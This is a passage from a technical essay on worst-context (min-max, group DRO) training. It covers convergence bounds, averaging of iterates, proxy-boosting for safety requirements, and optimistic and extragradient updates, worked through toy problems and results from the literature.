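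$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2-2\eta\,\big(F(\theta_t)-F(\theta^*)\big)+\eta^2G^2.$$

So each step brings the model closer to $\theta^*$ whenever the worst loss is more than $\eta G^2/2$ above its minimum. A run can't keep circling outside that margin, which shrinks in proportion to the step size $\eta$.

In the curved problem, the method ends up in chatter, hopping between $h/(1-h)$ and its negative, as the partial repairs did. At $h=0.1$ these points are ±0.111 and the worst loss is 1.235. At $h=0.01$ they are ±0.0101 and the worst loss is 1.020. The gradients near the optimum have size about 2, so the formula predicts bands of about 0.2 and 0.02.

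The method also settles on the straight-line losses, where the weighted step cycled forever. Once $x$ gets near zero, it stays within $h$ of zero, and the worst loss stays below $1+h$.

Decaying steps remove the chatter. If the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, as with steps proportional to $1/t$, the model itself converges to a best model. With a constant step and a fixed budget of $T$ steps, the same inequality bounds the average excess in worst loss by

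$$\frac{R^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2},$$

where $R$ is the starting distance from $\theta^*$. The best choice of $\eta$ makes this $RG/\sqrt T$, so halving the error takes four times as many steps.

The main drawback is the computation needed to find the worst context. Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, compare methods by how many times they evaluate the loss or gradient of a single training example. With $N$ examples in $M$ groups, the subgradient method takes about $N/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations to reach error $\varepsilon$, because it checks every example at each step. A sampling method with group weights takes about $M/\varepsilon^2$, if the losses are also bounded. For 100,000 examples, 10 groups and an error of 0.01, the subgradient method needs a billion evaluations and the sampling method 100,000, ignoring constants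 and logarithms. Carmon and Hausler's own method would need about two million, though it needs fewer than the sampling method when there are many groups.

A version that needs less computation estimates the losses from a small sample. If the context it picks has a true loss $\delta$ below the worst, the bound on the excess rises by at most $\delta$, so confusing two nearly tied contexts has little effect. Large ranking errors matter more, and they may partly explain the instability Sagawa and colleagues saw in an algorithm that picked the worst group, although their networks also had non-convex losses.

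### When one model satisfies every context

In both toy problems, no $x$ is best for A and B at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, point out that if some model has zero loss in every context, the average loss and the largest loss have the same minimisers. Any other weighted average that gives every context positive weight also has these minimisers.

At such a shared solution, each context's gradient is zero, so neither the worst-context step nor the weighted step moves the model, whatever the weights are. In the curved problem, however, the two gradients at $x=0$ are 2 and −2, which cancel only at the right weights.

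Even when a shared solution exists, repairing one context can damage performance in the other on the way to it. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the parameter settings with zero loss in context A form one line while those with zero loss in context B form another. The lines cross at the shared solution. If each round of retraining starts from the current model and moves to the nearest point on the other line, the distance to the crossing is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the lines. At 60 degrees, the distance halves every round. At 10 degrees, it falls by only 1.5% per round, so a tenfold improvement takes about 150 rounds. The worst context alternates throughout, but the losses keep falling. If each repair instead starts from scratch and always ends at the same point on its line, training can cycle even though a shared solution exists.

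A classical result on the perceptron, a simple linear classifier that changes only when it makes a mistake, rules out endless cycling. If some linear classifier $w^*$ separates the examples with a margin of 1, the perceptron makes at most

$$C=\lVert w^*\rVert^2\max_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

mistakes in total, whatever order the examples $x_i$ come in. A trainer who always picks an example that the model currently gets wrong must therefore run out of such examples.

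Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler build on bounds of this kind. Their algorithm treats each training example as its own context. It draws half of its examples at random and half according to exponentiated weights, and passes them to any learner with a bound on its total loss. After enough steps, a small random selection of the models produced during training has a low average loss on every example. A majority vote of roughly $\log m$ models then classifies all $m$ examples correctly. The proof gives a single averaged model only if the model's output is linear in its parameters, apart from a constant.

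The researchers tested the algorithm on face detection, using a convolutional network with 710,642 parameters. To make sure a shared solution existed, they first trained a network normally and discarded every image it misclassified. Their algorithm reached zero training error in about 30 passes through the data. Ordinary training still had an error of 0.13% after 14,000 passes, because by then the network could learn from only about one image in 769. Test error was 0.14% for their algorithm and 0.35% for ordinary training. The last model their algorithm produced also had zero training error, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

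When contexts share an optimal solution, they don't conflict at that solution, but the worst context is still worth monitoring during training. The average loss over 100 equally weighted contexts can be as low as 0.01 even when the loss in one of them is 1.

A solution that fits every group's training data may still fail on new data. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, large networks fitted nearly every training example under either objective, yet did badly on some groups in the test data. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with both average and worst-group training. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters, neither network could fit every training example. Worst-group test accuracy then rose to 86.7% with worst-group training, but fell to 37.8% with average training. The penalty improved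 generalisation by bringing back the conflict between groups, which meant that the worst group could again change during training.

In safety training, whether a shared solution exists depends heavily on which contexts are on the list. A model that refuses every request has zero loss in all seven harm areas that Bugaud tested. Refusing everything is no longer a solution once the list includes legitimate requests on the same subjects. Whether one change to a model can reduce several types of harm at once is an empirical question, discussed in the section on safety training.

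### When fixed weights are enough

If a developer knew the right weights in advance, they could fix them and train on an ordinary weighted average. With no second player adjusting the weights, there would be no rotation. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist if the losses are convex and continuous and the parameters lie in a bounded, closed, convex set. Any model that is optimal for the worst-context objective is then among the minimisers of some fixed weighted average.

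In the straight-line problem, the correct weights make every $x$ equally good, so they don't determine the solution. The slightest error in them sends the minimum to $x=1$ or $x=-1$, where the worst loss is 2. The curved problem is less sensitive to such errors. Its weighted loss has its minimum at $x=2u$, so a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5 gives $x=0.1$ and a worst loss of 1.21.

The correct weights depend on the solution, so finding them is no easier than solving the original problem. A common shortcut is to weight groups inversely to their size. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO, choosing the settings for each method by accuracy on held-out data:

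| Worst-group test accuracy | Average training | Inverse-size weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Inverse-size weights captured most of the gain on the two image tasks. On the language task they did slightly worse than training on the average loss, seemingly because they overemphasised the rare group at the expense of others. A group's size is a poor predictor of its difficulty, so these weights are worth trying as a baseline but don't replace the worst-context objective.

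With non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist, as in Sagawa and colleagues' example with worst losses of 0.6 and 1.0, but a weaker relation still holds. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, proved that for a finite list of contexts with differentiable losses, every local minimum of the worst-context objective is a *stationary point* of some fixed weighting, meaning that the weighted gradient is zero there. If no weighted average of the gradients were zero, some direction would lower every loss at once, so the model couldn't be at a local minimum of the largest loss.

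A stationary point may be a peak, however. Their example has one parameter $w$ and the losses

$$\tanh(1+w)+\epsilon w^2,\qquad \tanh(1-w)+\epsilon w^2,$$

with a very small $\epsilon$. The largest loss has its minimum at $w=0$, where it is 0.76. The equally weighted average has a local maximum there, so training with those weights moves away from the best model, towards points where one loss is close to 1.

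Adjusting the weights on the contexts during training doesn't fix this. Słowik and Bottou show that as the weight on the neglected context rises, the current minimum eventually vanishes and the model jumps to another minimum, where it neglects the other context. By symmetry, the weights can then drive it back. This resembles the retraining loop, but is caused by gradual changes in the weights. They interpret such jumps as a sign that the two goals are incompatible or that the model is too small. They expect larger networks to avoid the problem, but say that this needs more evidence.

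A converse holds without convexity. If a model is a local minimum of any fixed weighting of the losses, it is also a local minimum of the worst-context objective formed by subtracting from each loss its value at that model. This is because any nearby model that improved on it in every context would also have a lower weighted average. Choosing fixed weights therefore amounts to choosing, often implicitly, how much loss to accept in each context.

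### Non-convex losses

Even a local solution to a general min-max problem can be hard to find. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) shows that points where neither side can gain much by a small move always exist, if the moves are small enough. It also proves that finding such a point is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing Nash equilibria, a problem with no known fast algorithm. The number of times that any method must evaluate the objective or its gradient can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Ordinary minimisation is far easier, since gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of evaluations proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

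Their proof relied on constraints that link the two sides' choices, which worst-context training doesn't have. Several papers removed this assumption in 2026. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that the problem stays PPAD-hard when each side has its own separate bounds. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved that it also still takes an exponential number of evaluations. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proved that even with one variable per side, any deterministic method needs on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ evaluations to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. For an accuracy of one in a million, that is about a thousand evaluations, ignoring constants, whereas a method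 that halved its error with each evaluation would need 20.

All three 2026 results, however, concern objectives that are non-convex for one side and non-concave for the other. When the list of contexts is fixed, the worst-context objective is linear in the weights placed on the contexts, and therefore concave in them. Bernasconi and colleagues note that such problems remain tractable when the two sides have separate constraints, because known methods find a suitable local solution in a number of evaluations polynomial in the number of variables and $1/\varepsilon$. The hardness results therefore don't show that safety training over a fixed list must cycle. They become relevant when a second neural network generates the contexts, as in training against an automated attacker.

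Bernasconi and Castiglioni also connect hardness with cycling. In gradient descent, the loss is a *potential*, a quantity that keeps falling until the method is nearly done. They show that descent-ascent has no potential in general, which fits its tendency to cycle. With a fixed list of contexts, the worst loss can be a potential for a method that reduces it directly.

Common update rules can fail even when a problem is tractable. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, studied a large family of methods with noisy gradients and shrinking steps, including simultaneous and alternating descent-ascent and optimistic updates. They proved that all of these methods follow the same continuous-time motion in the long run. In some problems, that motion leads to a cycle that contains no stationary point, and the methods converge to the cycle. Hsieh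 et al. call such cycles *spurious attractors* and found them in two-variable problems that were almost linear in each variable.

A small change to the straight-line problem produces one, even though the weights still enter linearly. Add the same term, $\tfrac12x^4-0.12x^2$, to both losses. The best model is still $x=0$, with a worst loss of 1, but each loss now curves slightly downwards near that point. In continuous time the model follows

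$$\ddot x+(6x^2-0.24)\,\dot x+4x=0,$$

where dots stand for rates of change. This is the van der Pol oscillator, a standard example from physics. The middle term pushes the motion outwards when $x$ is small and damps it when $x$ is large. Runs that start near the best model move away from it, and runs that start further out come in, until both follow a cycle in which $x$ swings between about −0.4 and 0.4. The weight on A swings between about 0.1 and 0.9, and the worst loss repeatedly climbs to 1.39. Smaller steps don't help, because the cycle is already present in continuous time.

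The worst-context step avoids this problem with these losses because the largest loss still rises steadily on both sides of $x=0$. Small steps on whichever context is worse bring the model back to the optimum, where it oscillates by an amount that shrinks with the step size.

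## Averaging over training: what is guaranteed and for which model

Even when a model circles the saddle point forever, the average of the models it passes through can approach the best one. In the straight-line problem this takes one line to check. Each simultaneous step changes $u$ by $-2hx_t$, so adding up $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}x_t=\frac{u_0-u_T}{2hT}.$$

As long as the weights stay within their bounds, the numerator is at most 1 in size, so the average shrinks like $1/T$. In the run tabulated earlier, the model at step 32 has $x=0.374$ and a worst loss of 1.374. The average of the 32 models before it has $x=0.002$ and a worst loss of 1.002, even though the run spiralled outwards throughout.

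The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) works through a similar game with payoff $(x-5)(y-5)$, in which both sides clip their values and take steps that shrink like $1/\sqrt t$. The averages converge to the saddle point even though the current values never converge to it.

### The regret argument

The general reason involves regret, measured here as a total over the run instead of an average. Write $f(\theta,\lambda)=\sum_i\lambda_iL_i(\theta)$ for the weighted loss. After $T$ steps the two regrets are

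$$\mathrm{Reg}_\theta=\sum_t f(\theta_t,\lambda_t)-\min_\theta\sum_t f(\theta,\lambda_t),\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_\lambda=\max_i\sum_t L_i(\theta_t)-\sum_t f(\theta_t,\lambda_t).$$

The model and the weights can both have low regret without converging. The model only has to do about as well as any fixed model would have done against the same sequence of weights, and no fixed model does well against weights that keep oscillating.

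The argument has three steps.

1. Add the two regrets. The losses that the run actually incurred cancel. Because $f$ is linear in the weights, averaging it over all the $\lambda_t$ is the same as using the average weights $\bar\lambda$. Dividing by $T$ leaves
$$\max_i\frac1T\sum_tL_i(\theta_t)\;-\;\min_\theta f(\theta,\bar\lambda)=\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_\theta+\mathrm{Reg}_\lambda}{T}.$$
2. Let $L^*$ be the lowest achievable worst loss. The second term on the left can't exceed $L^*$, since a weighted average never exceeds the largest loss. So in every context, the loss averaged over the run is at most $L^*$ plus the total regret divided by $T$. This is a bound for the random mixture, and it holds whether or not the losses are convex.
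3. If the losses are convex, the averaged model's loss in each context is at most the average loss over the run. The left-hand side is then at least the duality gap of the averaged model and averaged weights, so that gap is also at most the total regret divided by $T$.

The gap therefore goes to zero if both regrets grow more slowly than $T$. Freund and Schapire published this result for two-player zero-sum games in 1999, and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends it to networks of many players.

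With suitable step sizes, gradient descent on convex losses and the exponentiated update can both keep regret to about $\sqrt T$. If the model side fully minimises the weighted loss at every round, its regret is never positive, so only the weights' regret counts. In this case, for losses between 0 and 1, *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) bounds the mixture's excess by $\sqrt{2\log m/T}$, which is about 0.021 for $m = 10$ contexts and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds. If training only gets within a factor $\alpha$ of the lowest weighted loss, which is itself an assumption for a neural network, $\alpha L^*$ replaces $L^*$ in the bound.

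### Why the mixture and the averaged model differ

In the curved problem, the retraining loop gives a worst loss of 4 for each saved model, 2 for the random mixture and 1 for the averaged model. For a squared loss, the average of $(x_t-1)^2$ equals $(\bar x-1)^2$ plus the variance of the $x_t$. The averaged model's loss is just the first term, which is 1 here, while the mixture's loss adds the variance, which is another 1. With straight-line losses, the spread of the $x_t$ adds nothing to the loss, so the mixture and the averaged model both have a worst loss of 1.

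The averaged model is optimal in this loop only because the two contexts are mirror images. If the loss in B were $4(x+1)^2$, retraining would still alternate between 1 and −1, and the average would still be $x=0$, where the worst loss is 4. The best model would be $x=-\tfrac13$, with a worst loss of 1.78. The regret argument doesn't guarantee a good average here, because full retraining always fits the model to the previous round's worst context, so its regret is high.

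Without convexity, averaging parameters can produce a model worse than any of those averaged. For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of two hidden units, each of which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. With input weights of 1 and −1, the network computes the absolute value of its input. Swapping the units gives input weights of −1 and 1 and the same function. Averaging the two networks gives input weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

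Something like this happens in real networks. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared 50 transformers, each about 99% accurate on the same number-theory task. Along the straight line between the weights of any two, the lowest accuracy ranged from 11% to 82%. Reordering one network's units to match another's can help, and *BUMP* (2026) cites work in which this removed the loss of performance between the two.

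Averaging the networks' *outputs* is much safer because common losses such as cross-entropy are convex in the prediction, even though they aren't convex in the parameters. Chen and colleagues use this convexity to prove that an ensemble that averages the predictions of all $T$ networks meets the bound for the random mixture. However, the ensemble must run every network on every input.

They also prove that finding a single model with a comparable guarantee is NP-hard in general, even for someone who can minimise any weighted loss exactly. Sometimes no such model exists. For example, if $x$ in the straight-line problem could only be 1 or −1, either model alone would have a worst loss of 2, while the mixture would still have an expected loss of 1 in each context.

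### Pseudo-regret and dynamic regret

A training run can have a good average in every context while always doing badly somewhere. Zang and colleagues distinguish two totals that treat such a run differently:

$$\text{pseudo-regret}=\max_i\sum_tL_i(\theta_t)-TL^*,\qquad \text{dynamic regret}=\sum_t\max_iL_i(\theta_t)-TL^*.$$

Pseudo-regret uses one context for the whole run, while dynamic regret uses the worst context at each step. Pseudo-regret divided by $T$ equals the random mixture's worst expected loss minus $L^*$.

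Alternating updates in the straight-line problem show how far apart pseudo-regret and dynamic regret can be. With $h=0.1$ and a start at $x=0.2$, the model circles the equilibrium forever at a roughly constant distance. After 1,000 steps, pseudo-regret is at most about 1, because the positive and negative values of $x$ cancel, while dynamic regret is about 130 and keeps growing linearly.

The terms of dynamic regret can't cancel, since no model has a worst loss below $L^*$. If dynamic regret averages 0.01 per step, at most a tenth of the saved models can have a worst loss more than 0.1 above $L^*$, so a developer who picks one at random will probably get a reasonable model. But low dynamic regret doesn't guarantee that the last model is good. The bound given earlier for small steps on the worst context is a bound on dynamic regret, so that method can't keep circling far from the optimum.

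Controlling dynamic regret is harder when each step reveals only the loss of the context that the model trains on. For convex losses, Zang and colleagues bound dynamic regret with a sampler that discounts old losses, and the error per step shrinks like $(m/T)^{1/4}$ for $m$ contexts and $T$ steps. Earlier methods control pseudo-regret at the faster rate of $(m/T)^{1/2}$. With 10 contexts and 100,000 steps, the two rates give 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the slower rate with such limited feedback. Re-evaluating old examples on the current model restores the faster rate but requires many more evaluations.

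### Proxy-boosting

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, build a method for safety training on the regret argument. Their contexts are requirements, each with its own loss, its own distribution of examples and a threshold that the expected loss must not exceed. They call a requirement a *proxy*, because it stands in for one part of what the developer wants. Their method, *proxy-boosting*, starts with equal weights on $n$ requirements and repeats three steps for $B$ rounds:

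1. Train a model on the weighted average of the losses.
2. Draw fresh examples for each requirement (one is enough) and measure the model's loss minus the threshold.
3. Apply the exponentiated update to the weights, with that difference in place of the loss.

The output is the random mixture of all $B$ models.

The theorem assumes that losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1 and that some single model meets every requirement with slack of at least $s$. It also assumes a *learning oracle*, meaning that the training in step 1 comes within a fixed $\xi<s$ of the lowest weighted expected loss, whatever the weights are. Each trained model's weighted loss is then at least $\rho=s-\xi$ below the weighted average of the thresholds. If the models kept violating one requirement, its weight would grow until it dominated that average, and the next model would have to meet it.

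Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that with a step size of $\rho/2$ and

$$B\ge\frac{32\log((n+1)/\delta)}{\rho^2}$$

rounds, the mixture's expected loss is at least $\rho/4$ below the threshold for every training requirement, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 requirements, $\delta=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$, the logarithm is 11.51, so $B$ is about 37,000. Every round is a separate call to the training procedure.

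| Requirements | $\rho$ | Training calls ($\delta=0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 4,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 37,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 59,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 3.7 million |

Adding requirements takes little extra training, but reducing the slack $\rho$ takes much more. This matters for safety because a loss can't be negative, so $\rho$ can't exceed the strictest threshold. For example, requiring the model to comply with at most 1% of harmful requests forces $\rho$ to be 0.01 or less.

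No laboratory could train a large model from scratch 37,000 times, but the training actually needed could be less, for two reasons. First, the bound is loose. The general inequality behind it gives the same guarantee with about 3,100 rounds if the developer draws 100 fresh examples per requirement each round and tunes the step size. Chen and colleagues also have a bound better suited to small losses. Suppose there are 1,000 contexts, the best model fails at most 0.5% of the time in each, and the developer will accept 1%. Their bound requires about 11,000 rounds, assuming exact minimisation and exact measurement of the losses, whereas the formula above with $\rho=0.005$ gives about 15 million.

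Second, consecutive training problems are nearly the same. At $\rho=0.1$, one update changes the ratio between two weights by at most about 11%, so a developer could continue from the previous model instead of starting again. With only one gradient step per round, this becomes much like group DRO with a random mixture at the end. But the oracle assumption has to hold at every round, and nobody has proved that it does when a neural network is trained only briefly each round. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not settle how much computation the oracle needs.

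The guarantee also applies only to the mixture as a whole. If the threshold for harmful compliance were 10%, a mixture in which one model in twenty complied with every request could satisfy it, and an attacker could keep trying until one of those models responded. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) makes the same point about random classifiers in general. Even one that is right 99% of the time on each input will probably err within a few hundred attempts.

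### Making the average the last model

Cai and colleagues made the running average the model that training uses. Each side runs an ordinary learning rule in the background, which proposes $x_1,x_2,\dots$, but plays the average $\bar x_t$ of the proposals so far. The learning rule needs feedback on how each option would have done against the other side's latest proposal, but the other side played its average instead. If payoffs are linear, each side can recover the missing feedback by multiplying the latest feedback by $t$ and subtracting the feedback it recovered for all earlier proposals. The background rules then behave exactly as they would on their own, so the last iterate of the new procedure is the average iterate of the old one.

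For example, suppose the background rule for the model in the straight-line problem proposes $x=1$ and then $x=-1$. The procedure plays 1 and then 0, and the losses in A are 0 and 1. From these, the weight side computes $2\times1-0=2$, which is the correct loss in A at $x=-1$. In the curved problem, the same proposals also give losses of 0 and 1, so the weight side again computes 2, but the correct loss is 4. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to general convex losses, let alone neural networks.

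The method is fast where it applies. With optimistic multiplicative weights as the background rule, the error of the last iterate after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $\log d/T$, where $d$ is the number of options. This guarantee holds at every step. A guarantee for only the final step would be trivial, since one could run any low-regret method for $T-1$ steps and output the average at step $T$.

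The method is sensitive to noise because the subtraction multiplies measurement errors by $t$. At step 1,000, an error of 0.01 in a measured loss becomes an error of about 10 in the recovered one. To reduce this noise when each side sees only the payoff of the option it tried, Cai and colleagues repeat each strategy for a number of rounds that grows like $t^4$, and the error shrinks only like $T^{-1/5}$.

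Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, proved that no method can guarantee a last-iterate rate faster than $T^{-1/4}$ when neither side sees the other's moves, although the average can reach $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 100 million rounds at the slower rate and 10,000 at the faster one. This limit probably matters less for worst-context training, because one program runs both sides. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) achieves the faster rate for the last iterate when each side can see the other's moves.

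For convex losses, a related idea works if we treat the worst-context objective as a one-player problem. *Gradient-Variation Online Adaptivity for Accelerated Optimization with Hölder Smoothness* (2025) describes Cutkosky's method, which takes each gradient at the running average of the past models. Using the gradient of the worst context for that average bounds the average's worst loss. The bound therefore applies to the current model, which is the running average.

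### Getting one deployable model

A laboratory deploys the last model, which a guarantee about the average iterate does not cover. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), which studies language models that train against their own earlier outputs, lists this as a limitation of its theorem. Keeping the whole mixture is possible but takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per parameter, 37,000 copies of a model with 8 billion parameters would take up about 590 terabytes.

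One response to cycling is to deploy a moving average of the parameters, which many developers already compute. In the alternating run above, $x$ swings between about −0.2 and 0.2, while a moving average with a memory of about 100 steps swings only between −0.01 and 0.01. The average has to cover several cycles of about 31 steps each, so with a memory of 10 steps it still reaches 0.09.

Zang and colleagues' theorem about a moving average has the same feature. It applies to convex losses and discount factors of at least $1-1/T$, so the latest model gets at most about 2.7 times the weight of the first. The average therefore spans the entire run and mildly favors recent models, whereas most moving averages used in practice cover a much shorter stretch of training.

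Averaging nearby checkpoints works well in large language models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model made by averaging the last six checkpoints, taken 25 optimiser steps apart, which outperforms each of them. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such averaging helps most when the learning rate is high and the checkpoints are well spaced. These results come from ordinary pre-training, so they show that averaging can reduce noise but not that it can cancel a rotation. The A.X K2 window spans about 125 steps, which in the straight-line problem would be about four laps at $h=0.1$ but less than half a lap at $h=0.01$.

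A longer window covers more of the cycle but combines models that are further apart, which makes averaging riskier. The usual measure of this risk is the *loss barrier*, the highest loss on the straight line between two models minus the average of their own losses. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured it between language models fine-tuned for different tasks, perhaps the closest available comparison to models from opposite sides of a cycle. The barrier grew with the length of fine-tuning but stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overfitted models. The fine-tuning was low-rank, which restricts how far the parameters can move. A developer averaging over a cycle should measure the barrier separately in each context, because it could be low for the overall loss but high in the context that matters.

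Another option is to average the weights on the contexts instead of the models, then train one model with those averaged weights fixed. The weights are a list of numbers, so averaging them is always possible. DoReMi, a method for choosing the mix of training data for language models, works this way. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) suggests the same step for turning a randomized classifier into a fixed one, but warns that it may reduce accuracy or slightly violate the constraints. Like any fixed weights, the averaged weights would work in the curved problem but not in the straight-line one.

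The third option is *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of several others. If the student imitates the mixture's averaged predictions and its loss in every context is within $\varepsilon$ of theirs, their guarantee also holds for the student, with $\varepsilon$ added to the bound. Developers already distil many models into one at scale. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists, including one for safety, and according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a student recovered 97.0% of the average gain of six specialists, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method.

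These figures are encouraging, but a high average recovery doesn't rule out a large loss in one context. The teachers were also specialists, each responsible for its own domain, whereas a random mixture gives every request to a randomly chosen model. For a run stuck in the retraining loop, using specialists could work better than a random mixture. The loop produces a very good model for each context, so if a request reveals its context, the student can learn from the right teacher. This can't help where one request has to satisfy two conflicting requirements.

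## Optimistic updates: how they stop rotation and how slow they can be

Averaging leaves the rotation in place and extracts a good model from it afterwards. An *optimistic update* damps the rotation during training, so the last iterate itself can converge. Each side uses a guess at its next gradient instead of its current one. The guess is the current gradient plus the change since the previous step, or twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If $f_t$ is the weighted loss at step $t$ and $\varphi$ stands for the weights, the updates are

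$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,(2\nabla_\theta f_t-\nabla_\theta f_{t-1}),\qquad \varphi_{t+1}=\varphi_t+\eta\,(2\nabla_\varphi f_t-\nabla_\varphi f_{t-1}).$$

### Damping in the straight-line problem

With $u=\lambda-\tfrac12$ and step size $h$ as before, the optimistic version of the straight-line problem is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+2h(2u_t-u_{t-1}),\qquad u_{t+1}=u_t-2h(2x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

For $h$ up to ¼, the larger eigenvalue of this update has squared size

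$$\frac{1+\sqrt{1-16h^2}}{2}.$$

At $h=0.1$ this is 0.958, so each optimistic step shrinks the distance from the saddle point by about 2.1%, whereas each plain step increases it by 2.0%. Here is the earlier plain run next to an optimistic run from the same starting point. The optimistic run takes a plain first step because it has no previous gradient yet.

| Step | $x$, plain | $x$, optimistic | Worst loss, plain | Worst loss, optimistic |
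|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 8 | −0.002 | −0.013 | 1.002 | 1.013 |
| 16 | −0.274 | −0.147 | 1.274 | 1.147 |
| 24 | 0.008 | 0.028 | 1.008 | 1.028 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.101 | 1.374 | 1.101 |

The optimistic run still circles, taking about 31 steps per lap, but each lap is roughly half the size of the one before. After 100 steps, $x$ stays within 0.025 of zero.

A plain step moves along the tangent, which increases the distance from the saddle point by a fraction of about $2h^2$. Optimistic updates counter this drift by using the change in the gradient from one step to the next. As the run circles the saddle point, its direction of travel keeps turning towards the centre, so this change pushes it inward by about $4h^2$ of the distance. The inward push is twice the outward drift, so the distance shrinks by a net fraction of about $2h^2$.

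Because the damping depends on $h^2$, small steps make it very weak. At $h=0.01$ the distance takes about 3,500 steps to halve, compared with 33 at $h=0.1$. The best step size in this problem is $h=1/4$, where the distance eventually falls by 29% a step. The method diverges when $h$ is above about 0.29.

Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, explain the damping through an older method, the *proximal point* method. It moves each side using the gradient at the point where the step will end:

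$$x_{t+1}=x_t+2hu_{t+1},\qquad u_{t+1}=u_t-2hx_{t+1}.$$

Squaring and adding, as for the plain step, shows that this divides the squared distance by $1+4h^2$, the factor by which a plain step multiplies it. But the new point appears on both sides of the equations, so we have to solve for it, which is easy here but usually impractical for a neural network. The optimistic update avoids this by estimating the gradient at the new point from the last two gradients.

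With many parameters, the weakest coupling limits the speed. Mokhtari and colleagues prove that when $f$ is bilinear with a square, invertible matrix, the number of steps needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows like $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is the squared ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. If the step size is tuned to the strongest coupling so that its rotation shrinks by 29% a step, a rotation with a tenth of that coupling shrinks by only 0.13%.

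Optimistic updates can also help when the losses are curved. In the curved problem at $h=0.1$, the distance shrinks by about 20% a step with optimistic updates and 2% with plain ones. At $h=0.01$ the rates are closer, 1.1% and 0.9%, because the curvature provides most of the damping when steps are small.

### Extragradient and the cost of looking ahead

*Extragradient* reaches a similar result by actually looking ahead. It takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, returns to the starting point and takes the real step with the new gradient. This requires two gradients per update. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe the optimistic update as a cheaper version that uses the gradient from the previous look-ahead in place of the first one. (The two descriptions match exactly only when neither side has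 bounds.)

The table compares the methods on the straight-line problem, ignoring its bounds. The method in the last row alternates updates in group DRO's order, with the weights first, and uses an optimistic update only for the weights.

| Update | Distance per step at $h=0.1$ | Model gradients per step | Converges for $h$ below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, simultaneous | grows 2.0% | 1 | never |
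| Plain, alternating | no lasting change | 1 | never |
| Extragradient | shrinks 1.9% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Optimistic on both sides | shrinks 2.1% | 1 | 0.29 |
| Alternating, optimistic weights only | shrinks 2.0% | 1 | 0.58 |

Extragradient roughly doubles the computation and gives about the same damping at this step size. The fully optimistic update instead stores the previous gradient, which takes another 16 gigabytes of memory for a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each.

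The version in the last row stores only the previous loss in each context, so it adds almost no overhead to group DRO. But the order of the updates matters, because the distance still grows by about 0.09% a step if the two sides move simultaneously and only the weights are optimistic.

### From Popov to adversarial networks

The optimistic update long predates its use in machine learning. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, traces it to a 1980 paper by Popov, four years after Korpelevich introduced extragradient. Popov proved that the last iterate converges to a saddle point if the objective is smooth, convex for one side and concave for the other, and the step size is below $1/(3L)$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change. In the straight-line problem $L=2$, so the theorem covers steps below 1/6. It still holds with the bounds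 on $x$ and the weights, but it gives no rate of convergence.

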